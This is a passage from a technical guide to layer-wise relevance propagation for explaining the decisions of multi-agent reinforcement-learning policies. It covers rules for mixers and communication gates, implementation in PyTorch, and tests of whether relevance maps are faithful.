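|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| State | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The last column counts each product twice, once for each factor, so it fails the conservation check.

Passing relevance from the weights to the state needs a rule for the absolute value. Since |0| = 0 and the function is linear on either side of zero, the tangent and the chord agree, and the relevance passes through unchanged. Suppose the state has two features, s₁ = s₂ = 1, and the first weight is |s₁ − 3s₂| = 2. Under the equal split, this weight's relevance is 1. The sum inside the absolute value is −2, with contributions of 1 and −3, so the epsilon rule gives s₁ a relevance of −0.5 and s₂ a relevance of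 1.5. Dividing by this sum is stable, because when it is close to zero, the weight and its relevance are also small.

The real mixer has a hidden layer, which adds an ELU activation and a second product. The identity rule applies to the ELU because ELU(0) is zero. The tangent would lose relevance when the sum z is negative. At z = −2, for example, ELU outputs −0.86 but the slope times z is −0.27, so 69% would go to the constant. The second product makes the equal split harder to defend, because each agent's value receives a quarter of its term instead of a half. A deeper mixer would reduce the agents' shares further, for reasons unrelated to the agents.

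The fixed-weight rule does better here. In an example with two hidden neurons, the agents' weights are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), and the biases are −1 and −3.5. The neurons' sums are 2 and −2. With outgoing weights of 2 and 1 and a final bias of 1, Q_tot is about 4.14. The rule gives the agents 2.22 and 4.43 and the biases −2.51. The leave-one-out scores are 2.05 and 4.09, so the agents' shares are in the right order and nearly the right size.

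However, the fixed-weight shares depend on the zero point of each agent's value scale. All the mixer's weights are non-negative and ELU(z)/z is positive, so an agent's share always has the same sign as its value. Training only fits the team value, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. In the one-layer example, raising all of agent 1's values by 3 and lowering the bias by 6 leaves every action and team value unchanged, but the shares change from 2, 2 and a bias of 1 to 8, 2 and a bias of −5.

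A reference action solves this. Suppose "wait" has a value of 0.5 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. The terms wᵢ(Qᵢ(chosen) − Qᵢ(wait)) are then 1 and 1, and the remaining 3 is the team value if both had waited. Raising all of one agent's values by the same amount no longer changes its term. Training that uses such shares should include the same correction. I would use a reference action as the default for QMIX, with the weights fixed.

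Setting all the weights to 1 and the bias to 0 gives a simple test with a known answer. The one-layer mixer becomes VDN, and the fixed-weight rule should return the agents' own values.

### A rule for a communication gate

A learned gate multiplies a message by a number between 0 and 1, usually the sigmoid of a score u that the network computes. Suppose a teammate's message would add 3 to the robot's score for "wait" if the gate were fully open. If u is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the message adds 2.64.

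If the analyst wants to know how the robot used a message it let through, the message should receive the full relevance of 2.64, because the gate only routes it. This is the signal-takes-all rule for LSTM gates. But if the analyst wants to know why the message got through, the gate needs a share. The equal split gives 1.32 each to the message and the gate, and the gate's share then has to pass through the sigmoid to u.

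The identity rule does not suit a sigmoid. The tangent gives u a relevance of 0.31 and absorbs the other 1.01. The chord uses a half-open gate as its reference, which gives u a relevance of 0.57 and absorbs 0.75. The two differ most when the gate is nearly open or closed:

| Gate score u | Message adds | Relevance of u, tangent | Relevance of u, chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
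| 2 | 2.64 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| −4 | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.72 |

With u = −4, the robot ignored a message that would have raised the score by 3, and the chord shows this as a clearly negative share. The tangent mostly misses it, and also doesn't show why a fully open gate was open. The chord therefore seems better for questions about gates, but this conclusion rests only on the calculation, not on an experiment.

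Some agents use on-off switches instead, as in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A switch has no useful slope, because its output is flat except for a jump at the threshold. The analyst can hold the switch fixed while propagating relevance, then flip it and rerun the policy to measure its effect. To find out why the switch was on, the analyst can treat the score that the network compared with the threshold as a separate output and explain that score.

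The destination of the gate's relevance depends on which agent computes the gate. If the receiver computes it from its own observation, the relevance goes to the receiver's inputs, even though another agent sent the message.

### Implementation as a changed backward pass

Most of these rules need no separate LRP program. For neuron j, let cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ be its relevance per unit of output. A rule that divides relevance with changed weights w̃ᵢⱼ then becomes

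cᵢ = Σⱼ w̃ᵢⱼ (aⱼ/z̃ⱼ) cⱼ

where z̃ⱼ is the weighted sum that the rule uses as its denominator. Ordinary backpropagation has the same form, with the original weights and with the slope of the non-linear function in place of aⱼ/z̃ⱼ. At the end, Rᵢ = xᵢcᵢ, which is gradient times input with altered local gradients. Rules that can give relevance to an input of zero, such as the w-squared and bounded-input rules, don't fit this form, so the first layer may need its own code.

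In PyTorch the programmer can change the local gradients by rewriting the forward pass so that its values stay the same. Let stop(·) stand for the detach function that CP-LRP also relies on. The three common cases are:

- Fixed weights: stop(w) × Q
- Equal split: ½ × stop(w) × Q + ½ × w × stop(Q)
- Gamma rule: z̃ × stop(z/z̃), where z̃ is the weighted sum with enlarged positive weights

A useful check is that the network's outputs are the same before and after the rewrite.

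An LRP explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a second weighted sum in layers that use the gamma rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives times per image for the image model ViT-B/16 on one graphics processor. A plain gradient took 0.02 seconds, LRP with the gamma rule 0.08 and AttnLRP 0.10. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, took 1.12 seconds, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing image regions, took 6.71.

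Like training, the backward pass needs the stored outputs of every layer, at every time step if the policy is recurrent. Explaining all five actions of each of eight robots takes 40 backward passes, although these can run in batches.

### DynamicLRP and the computation graph

Most LRP software attaches rules to modules, the ready-made blocks from which programmers build networks. Zennit works this way, as does LxT, the AttnLRP implementation built on it, which needs an adapted copy of every model it supports. Mixers and message layers are often custom code that such libraries don't cover. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to single operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. PyTorch already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP follows that graph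 from the output back to the inputs.

PyTorch stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The sum a + b has a slope of 1 with respect to both terms, so the graph stores neither, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues towards the inputs until it finds a stored value. It recomputes a and b from that value, divides the relevance, and then applies the rules it postponed on the way. Residual connections can block this process, because the missing value may lie in a part of the graph that DynamicLRP can't reach until the promise is complete. It then looks ahead for the value without passing on any relevance.

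Lee and Millan Arias show that the running time is of the same order as that of an ordinary backward pass. The extra memory is at most proportional to the number of promises times the size of the largest stored activation. Repeated runs on the same network can reuse the promise paths, which would help when explaining many decisions by one policy.

With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. The other 25 were of two types. Coverage means that a rule exists, which is little evidence that the maps are faithful. The researchers tested faithfulness on four of the models. For the two image models, they compared DynamicLRP with specialised implementations using the area between perturbation curves (ABPC), which measures how much longer the model's score holds up when the least relevant pixels are blurred first rather than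 the most relevant ones.

| Model | Software | ABPC (higher is better) | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP was faster on the transformer (ViT) and slower on the convolutional network (VGG-16), and it used more memory on both. The tie on ViT is expected because the researchers chose settings that imitate AttnLRP. DynamicLRP's advantage on VGG-16 came from finding unimportant pixels, while Zennit was slightly better at finding important ones. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which image dataset was used with which model, so the figures should be read with some caution.

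On question answering, the most relevant token was inside the model's predicted answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This is a fairly easy known-answer test because these models answer by selecting a passage of the text.

The published list of operations omits the absolute value and ELU, which a QMIX mixer uses, and the sigmoid and tanh, which recurrent policies use. Lee and Millan Arias apply the identity rule to activation functions in general, which suits the absolute value, ELU and tanh but not the sigmoid. A gate and a message both appear in the graph as factors in a multiplication, so the analyst still has to decide which is which.

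The rules for additions need checking too. The addition rule in the paper's main example divides relevance by absolute size, the same division that made the robot's urgent delivery look like a reason for waiting. An analyst who wants signed shares for teammates should use the epsilon rule instead.

### Theories of rule design

Since Sixt and Landgraf's criticism of Deep Taylor decomposition, the rules have lacked an agreed justification. Three frameworks from 2026 propose new justifications, based on optimisation, game theory and measure theory.

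Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, describe a rule as the choice of a reference. The reference assigns a number ρᵢⱼ to each connection, taken from the forward pass. They prove that exactly one way of passing relevance back conserves it and has zero relative entropy, a measure of how far two distributions differ, from the reference's proportions:

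Rᵢ₍ⱼ₎ = (ρᵢⱼ / Σₖ ρₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ₍ⱼ₎ is the relevance neuron i receives from neuron j. Using all the contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and using only the positive ones gives z-plus. The minimum is always zero, so for known rules the optimisation divides relevance in proportion to the reference, as LRP has always done. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee faithfulness.

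The theory helps find mistakes, such as the alpha-beta rule's failure to conserve relevance at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. It also allows the weights of positive and negative contributions to vary from neuron to neuron. In one variant, a neuron's value divided by the largest value in its layer sets the weight of its positive contributions, and its negative contributions get the rest. This variant had the highest ABPC of the rules tested on the image model ConvNeXt-Tiny.

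This rule would be a poor choice for teams because it gives every share the same sign as the output, so a teammate that opposes the action appears to support it. In the two-agent network from the earlier sections, where agent 2's inputs lowered Q, it assigns relevances of +1.5 to agent 1 and +0.5 to agent 2.

Gibaru and Nyiri also measured stability by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16. The noise changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06% to 0.11%. They derive one new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, by comparing the relevance with the whole forward flow connection by connection instead of neuron by neuron. On VGG-16, its maps followed edges and textures in the lower layers. Their framework also covers networks that switch abruptly between sub-networks. Ordinary gradients don't exist at the switching point, where the framework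 gives a range of values. That range doesn't explain why the switch went one way.

*Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. At each neuron, the player to move either stops or continues to a neuron in the layer below, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's relevance depends on how often play reaches it on one player's turn minus how often play reaches it on the other's. One version of the game reproduces the gradient, and another reproduces the alpha-beta rule. The game keeps attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

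Changing the game produces new rules. For example, the second version raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before dividing relevance, where τ is a temperature. If two teammates contribute 3 and 1, the first teammate gets 75% of the relevance at τ = 1 and 90% at τ = 0.5. The network is the same in both cases, so the analyst should fix τ before comparing teammates.

On 565 test images, the best new setting for ViT-B/16 scored 0.711 for how well the relevance fell on the labelled object, against 0.644 for the best existing method. But removing the parts of the images that AttnLRP marked as most relevant lowered the model's score more, to 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better). The second result matters more for an agent, because nobody has a labelled outline of the teammate it should have attended to.

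The game also lets us compare two backward calculations as distributions over paths through the network. When the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, the distance between the calculations rose at the first randomised layer almost to its level for a fully random network. The plain game's relevance map on ViT-B/16 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after full randomisation. The distance can therefore reveal a change that isn't apparent from the map, but it doesn't make the map more informative.

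Xiong and colleagues define relevance as a normalised signed measure, which works like a probability except that it can be negative. Relevance is assigned to paths that pass through one neuron in each layer, and the relevances of all paths sum to 1. Adding the relevances of the right paths gives the relevance of any group of neurons, including groups spread over several layers. In the two-agent network, input x₂ had a relevance of 4 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. Dividing by the output of 2 gives x₂ a joint relevance of 2 with h₁ and −1 with h₂. The same calculation could show how much of a teammate's message acted through a particular part of the robot's network.

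To test this, they removed groups of neurons separately and together, and calculated how much of the output depended on both. On a small network for handwritten digits, joint relevance between two layers had a correlation of 0.947 with this measure, against 0.457 for the sum of ordinary LRP scores. Across three layers, the correlation fell to 0.447, against 0.010 for the summed scores. In VGG-16, it was 0.528 for pairs of channels but only 0.399 for clusters of neurons, where removing the neurons of each cluster scored 0.344. The method is useful for interactions but much less reliable for larger combinations.

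The framework's normalisation assumes that the sums it divides by are positive, but a team's expected return can be negative. Dividing by a negative team value would reverse the sign of every agent's share, so it is safer to report shares in the units of the output.

Xiong and colleagues' demonstration of why normalisation matters is also weaker than it looks, because they used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, which multiplies relevance by up to 1.5 at every step back in time. They trained a recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. The normalised relevance map peaked at step 80, while relevance in the unnormalised map grew enormously towards the early steps. Normalising this rule turns it into z-plus, which already conserves relevance.

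## Testing whether a relevance map is faithful

The theories of rule design don't establish whether a particular map is right, so the analyst has to test it on the policy in question. A map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network does when its inputs change. A map that assigns most of the relevance to the fallen shelf will look sensible to most people, but it is wrong if the robot stopped because its battery was low.

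Checking the conservation sum comes first because a bug in the code would spoil every later result. Tests on tasks with known evidence come last because they usually require training a policy specifically for the test. Nearly all the published scores come from language and image models. Multi-agent teams appear only in studies of how to remove an agent.

### The conservation sum

The sum check described earlier sets all biases to zero. To run it with the biases in place, the analyst records what every bias, stabiliser and softmax absorbs and checks that

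f(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ + R_absorbed

A program that returns twice the output for a single attention layer has probably counted each product of weight and value twice.

A deep network can absorb a large share of the relevance. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) measured this for its own method, a close relative of LRP that uses AttnLRP's softmax rule. On 200 factual prompts, the softmax biases absorbed about 2.3% in each layer. At that rate, the loss over 32 layers would be 53%. At the input, the normalised gap between the summed scores and the output was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. The method still had the best combined score on all three datasets in the paper's removal tests, which did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP. A large gap is therefore no reason to reject a map if the analyst knows where the relevance went.

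A correct sum is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because rules that give the agents very different shares can all conserve relevance. The sum also stays correct when a program mixes up the message slots and gives teammate 3's relevance to teammate 4.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test ranks the inputs by relevance, removes them one after another and runs the network again after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant inputs go first and hold up when the least relevant go first. Achtibat and colleagues average the output over the steps of each curve and take the difference:

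ΔA = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first)

This is the area between the perturbation curves from the previous section. For AttnLRP on the image model ViT-B/16, the averages were 7.67 and 1.48, a gap of 6.19.

An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds inputs back. Adding the least relevant first produces the same series of partial inputs as removing the most relevant first, in reverse order. With the same replacement values, the two tests give the same score, so reporting both adds no evidence.

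For the two-agent network, LRP-0 ranks the inputs x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃. Setting them to zero in that order, and then in the opposite order, gives these values of Q:

| Inputs removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Least relevant first | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.4 |

The gap is 4. The gamma rule and the alpha-beta rule also score 4, even though they assign different contributions to agent 1, because they rank the inputs in the same order and a deletion curve tests only the ranking. The z-plus rule produces ties, so its score lies between 2.8 and 4 depending on how the code breaks them.

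To test a map's ranking of teammates, the analyst removes all of a teammate's inputs together, so each curve has only a few points. Three teammates can be ranked in only six ways, so a random map finds the best order one time in six. The analyst therefore needs to test many decisions and compare the results with those of a random ranking.

Achtibat and colleagues ran the test on 3,200 images, 4,000 samples of film reviews and 4,000 samples of Wikipedia articles. For text, they replaced the whole vector of a removed token with zeros. A higher score indicates a more faithful relevance map.

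| Method | ViT-B/16, images | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not run | not run |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

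AttnLRP scores highest in every column, but the source of its advantage differs between models. On the image model, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule outside the attention module added 3.53, and AttnLRP's treatment of attention added only another 0.13. On LLaMA, the attention rules accounted for only about half of AttnLRP's advantage, raising the film-review score from 1.72 to 2.09. The rest of the gain, to 2.50, came from the feed-forward layers, where LLaMA multiplies a signal by a gate and AttnLRP divides the relevance between them. A policy with plain ReLU layers has no such gates, so it would probably gain less.

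Analysts also use this score to choose rules, which makes it a less trustworthy test of those rules. Achtibat and colleagues used the same perturbation test to search over rules and values of γ for their image models, and chose 0.25 for convolutional layers and 0.05 for most linear layers. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selects rules for three biological models in the same way. Holding the attention weights constant was part of the best combination for only one of them. The study took its gene rankings from one set of cells and masked the genes in another. Analysts of multi-agent policies can similarly choose rules on some episodes and report the score on others.

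### What to put in place of a missing teammate

The result of every removal test, like a leave-one-out score, depends on the baseline that replaces the removed input. For a teammate's message, the baseline could be the average message, messages replayed from recordings, or zeros, which the robot may never have received in training.

In the two-agent network, x₃ is 1 and Q is 2. Suppose x₃ was 0 in nine out of ten recorded steps and 5 in the rest, so its average is 0.5.

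| Replacement for x₃ | Q afterwards | Leave-one-out score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | −3 |
| Average (0.5) | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Replayed values | 5 in nine draws, −8 in one | −1.7 on average |

If x₃ is the strength of a warning, its average of 0.5 is a value no teammate ever sent. Replaying uses only values that teammates actually sent, and it also shows the spread of effects on Q. A warning of 1 lowered Q by 3 compared with silence but raised it by 10 compared with a strong warning. Both results are correct, but they measure the effect against different baselines.

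Replayed values can still form impossible combinations. For example, a recorded message may place a teammate at the loading dock while the robot's camera shows it in the aisle. The remedy is matched replay, which draws only from moments when the other inputs resembled the current ones. Sarpong and Commey formally define both matched and unrestricted replay and note that they give the same results only when the inputs are independent. Inputs from teammates who respond to the same events rarely are, so matched replay is better if there are enough recordings, though unrestricted replay is easier.

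Removing an agent from the environment raises the same problem. To estimate each agent's contribution to the team's reward, *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) excluded agents in three ways: the agent did nothing, acted at random, or copied the action of a randomly chosen teammate. Acting at random and copying a teammate gave results that differed by 20.5 reward units on average, while doing nothing and copying a teammate differed by 73.1. The study favors doing nothing, because random actions brought penalties that had little to do with the agent's real contribution. However, *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) points out that an idle agent can still appear in its teammates' observations and get in their way, and that few simulators can remove an agent in the middle of a run.

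*Agents that Matter* (2026) compares two interventions on teams of language models: removing an agent and replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B. Removal lowered the team's success in 91% of the cases measured, whereas 46% of the replacements had a positive effect. The coordinating agent scored between −0.16 and −0.34 under removal but between −0.04 and +0.03 under replacement. The team's structure breaks down without a coordinator, but a different model in that role did about as well. Similarly, zeroing a message measures the effect of having any message there, while replaying another message measures the effect of the content.

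Researchers can check how much the choice of replacement distorts a result. Jantsch and colleagues used zeros in their main tests, as earlier work had, and then compared their scores with activation patching, which overwrites one part of the network and measures how the output changes. Over 1,024 attention heads, the two measures had a correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because roughly 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that mattered, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the two measures gave every head the same sign. A policy with hundreds of irrelevant inputs will produce the same pattern, so reporting agreement separately for the influential inputs is useful.

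### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

A deletion curve ignores the size of the relevances. Correlating them with leave-one-out scores takes size and sign into account, and You and colleagues made this their main test. They used two versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify film reviews, one on single sentences (SST) and one on full reviews (IMDB). For each text they masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the score of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with the relevances. The table gives the average correlation and the gap between the deletion curves. Among the comparison methods, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, and attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

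| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger deletion gap. AttnLRP was better at finding the words whose removal hurt most, while CP-LRP was better at finding those that could be removed with little effect. The paper's introduction says in general terms that CP-LRP lags behind on deletion and insertion, but its results support this only for SST, since CP-LRP has the larger gap on IMDB.

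To find which layers accounted for the difference, You and colleagues started from AttnLRP and held the attention weights constant in only some layers. On SST, doing this in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve. Doing it in the first six raised it to only 0.29. The best result from a single layer was 0.32, from the tenth.

The IMDB results are less consistent. Changing the last three layers raised the deletion gap from 6.36 to 6.72 but lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, and changing the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30. Most of the evidence that AttnLRP goes wrong mainly in the middle and later layers therefore comes from SST. The SST gaps are also noisy. Holding the weights constant in layers 2 to 12 gave a gap of 0.98, and adding layer 1 reduced it to 0.79, so a difference of 0.04 between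 the two methods means little.

You et al. blame the softmax rule. First, when all its logits are zero, a softmax still spreads attention evenly, which reflects no evidence. Second, when several logits are large but similar, the slope at that point doesn't capture how much would change if one input were removed. The second reason is stronger, because AttnLRP's rule already assigns no relevance to a logit of zero.

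Leave-one-out scores also have implementation invariance, which AttnLRP lacks. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, each factor's leave-one-out score is 24 in any order of multiplication, but its AttnLRP relevance depends on the order. In the digit-recognition networks that differed only in the order of multiplication, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave both networks the same map, but that map's correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so an invariant method can still be unfaithful by this test.

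Invariance is easy to test on a policy. The programmer regroups a product, such as gate × weight × value, checks that the outputs are unchanged and compares the two maps. If a teammate's rank changes, one repair treats the whole product as a single operation and divides its relevance equally among the factors, which gives each factor 8 in the example. You et al. suggest a more ambitious version, merging whole attention blocks before propagating relevance, but have not tested it.

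### When leave-one-out is the wrong standard

Leave-one-out scores are an attractive reference because they depend only on what the network computes. They are misleading when inputs duplicate each other or affect the output only in combination.

Suppose two teammates send the robot the same warning. Their attention weights are 0.5 each, both values are 4, and the score for "wait" is 4. Masking either teammate moves all the attention to the other and leaves the score at 4, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. CP-LRP gives each teammate 2, which is a reasonable account of what produced the score, but a test that correlates relevance with leave-one-out scores would count it as an error. For products, leave-one-out scores can add up to more than the output. Setting any factor of 2 × 3 × 4 to zero lowers the output from 24 to 0, so the three scores add up to 72.

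The IMDB results in the table above show a sign of the same problem. Ranking words by their leave-one-out scores produced a deletion gap of 3.14, less than half of what either LRP variant achieved. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so removing one word changes little. Part of the shortfall may also come from the test, which removed blocks of 16 tokens although the leave-one-out scores were for single tokens. Either way, a method that matched leave-one-out perfectly would have done worse on the deletion test than both LRP variants.

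For a team, it makes sense to remove pairs of teammates as well as single ones, which takes 8 + 28 = 36 extra runs per decision with eight teammates. If removing a pair has a much larger effect than the two single removals added together, the teammates' messages duplicate each other. If the effect is much smaller, each message probably has little effect without the other. A low correlation between the map's relevance scores and the leave-one-out effects counts against the map only when the messages neither duplicate nor depend on each other.

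Agreement with another attribution method is no substitute for a faithfulness test. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and co-workers compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained policy should change when the policy's weights do. The test replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same observation, and then repeats this layer by layer toward the input.

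Other rules besides z-plus also fail this test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that change the backward pass, including LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition and Guided Backpropagation, and found that the explanations of all but DeepLIFT did not depend on the parameters of later layers. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The paper also introduced cosine similarity convergence, which measures how alike two backward passes become as they move toward the input. In the earlier example with neurons A and B, the similarity between the two maps rises from 0 to 0.9999 after four layers.

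Whether LRP passes the test depends on the rule. LRP-0 passes on ReLU networks because it equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends on the weights of every layer. The epsilon rule with a small ε behaves the same way. Combinations that use LRP-0 in the dense layers and z-plus below them only partly pass.

In the two-agent network, lowering the output weight of h₁ from 2 to 1 turns Q into the rival action's value, Q′ = −1. The z-plus map changes from 1, 1, 0, 0 to −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, which is the original map multiplied by −0.5. The LRP-0 map changes from 4, 2, −3, −1 to 2, 0, −2, −1, so its pattern also changes, with x₂'s relevance dropping to zero. Maps should therefore be compared by cosine similarity or rank correlation, which don't depend on overall magnitude.

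Even after every layer is randomised, the relevance map will still somewhat resemble the original, because under most rules an input's relevance includes its own value as a factor. A teammate that sends large numbers therefore tends to get a large share of the relevance from any network. The baseline is the correlation between the trained policy's map and the map of a fully random network, and the correlation should fall towards this baseline as soon as the top layers are randomised.

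Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the weights. Gradient times input passes easily but scored 0.12 on the LLaMA film reviews, barely better than a random ranking.

### Tasks with known evidence

Arras and colleagues built a test of this kind for language models, in which the model chooses between singular and plural verbs in about 29,000 samples from real text. The evidence for the choice is the verb's subject, which a grammar parser located, so a good map should highlight it. They scored maps only for samples that the model got right.

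The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights constant but doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not run | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
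| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but loses to it on GPT-2. The larger versions of all three models show the same pattern, and Arras and colleagues cannot explain it. This is a strong reason to retest a rule set before using it on a different policy.

Achtibat and colleagues used questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. The token with the highest AttnLRP relevance was part of the answer in 96% of cases for Mixtral 8x7B and 94% for Flan-T5-XL, compared with 50% and 91% for CP-LRP. Mixtral uses an extra softmax to route each token to specialised sub-networks. Replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one type of layer at a time raised the Mixtral score from 50% to 70% after the attention layers, 78% after the gated feed-forward layers and 96% after the routing layers.

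Such tests can give misleading scores when their answer key is wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with that key and 0.81 with the corrected one, using a measure based on the rank of the subject.

Measures of faithfulness can also be misleading. One checked whether the subject's tokens had positive relevance and all other tokens had zero or negative relevance. Gradient times input scored best, at close to chance, and most other methods scored below chance. The measure was flawed because words other than the subject can legitimately support the correct verb form.

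The deeper weakness is that the network may not use the evidence people expect it to use. Achtibat and colleagues concede that their models may rely on more than the marked answer. For the warehouse, the analyst could train robots in a simulation where only one teammate can see the fallen shelf, while the others send messages of the same form about other aisles. Before scoring any map, the analyst should change that teammate's message and check that the receiving robot's action changes. If it doesn't, the robot may have learnt to infer the shelf's position from its teammates' movements, and a map that gives the message no relevance would be correct.

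Simple tasks can also make a method look better than it is, as the LSTM subtraction task did for gradient times input. A planted task should therefore use the same architecture and roughly the same number of agents as the policy the analyst wants to explain.

### Acceptance checklist

The thresholds here are suggestions for a starting point and have no published standard behind them.

1. In double precision, the input relevances and the recorded absorbed relevance add up to the output to within 0.1%.
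2. On episodes that played no part in choosing the rules, the deletion gap is clearly larger than for a random ranking and for gradient times input.
3. The signs of the most influential teammates' shares match their leave-one-out scores under both zeroing and replay. Where the two replacements disagree, the report states which comparison it used.
4. Removing pairs of teammates has shown whether any of them duplicate or depend on each other.
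5. Randomising the output layer changes the map by more than its scale, and so does explaining a different action.
6. Regrouping the products in the code leaves the ranking of teammates unchanged.
7. In a task with planted evidence that the policy demonstrably uses, the right teammate comes first far more often than chance. With four teammates, chance is 25%.

A map that fails item 1 needs debugging before anyone interprets it. If it fails item 2 or 5, the rules need changing, starting with the dense layers. If it fails item 3 or 4, the reason may be only that the teammates' inputs interact. In that case, the analyst should report the shares together with the removal results.

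## Finding the observations and teammates behind one agent's action

An analyst needs relevance maps of many decisions to support a claim about a policy, such as that a warehouse robot relies on its teammates' warnings whenever it enters an aisle. The analyst sums the relevance of each entity, such as a teammate or a shelf, and tracks the sums over an episode. Comparing these sums with those of another policy given the same observations shows where the two differ. If a large share of the relevance falls on something irrelevant to the task, the policy may fail when that thing changes. The studies below developed these steps on agents that learn alone, mostly in video games.

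### Following relevance through a game

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the Q-value of the best action at each step of a game. They used the z-plus rule in most layers. At the bottom they used the w-squared rule, because Breakout's black background has a value of zero and would otherwise get no relevance. To fit a whole game into one picture, they summed each relevance map across the width of the screen, leaving one value for each height, and put the results side by side in time order. The ball's path then appears as a zigzag.

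A single map would miss how relevance shifts over a game of Breakout or Pinball. Early in Breakout, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and the paddle received some only briefly as the ball came down towards it. Once the ball sped up, relevance also appeared on the column of bricks where the agent was digging its tunnel. After the ball broke through, relevance stayed on the area above the wall even while the ball was below it. In Pinball, the agent first sent the ball through a pipe four times to earn an extra ball, and the maps highlighted the icons that track these passes. After the fourth pass, relevance moved from the icons to a second pipe, where the agent could keep scoring.

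Many moments in a game are not worth explaining, because every action leads to much the same result. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much the choice of action mattered by dividing the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values by the highest. For a fully trained Breakout network, this ratio was close to zero except when a falling ball came near the paddle. Someone studying a team could find the decisive moments in the same way, but the gap between the two highest Q-values is a safer measure. The ratio changes when all Q-values rise by the same amount, and it turns negative when the highest Q-value is below zero.

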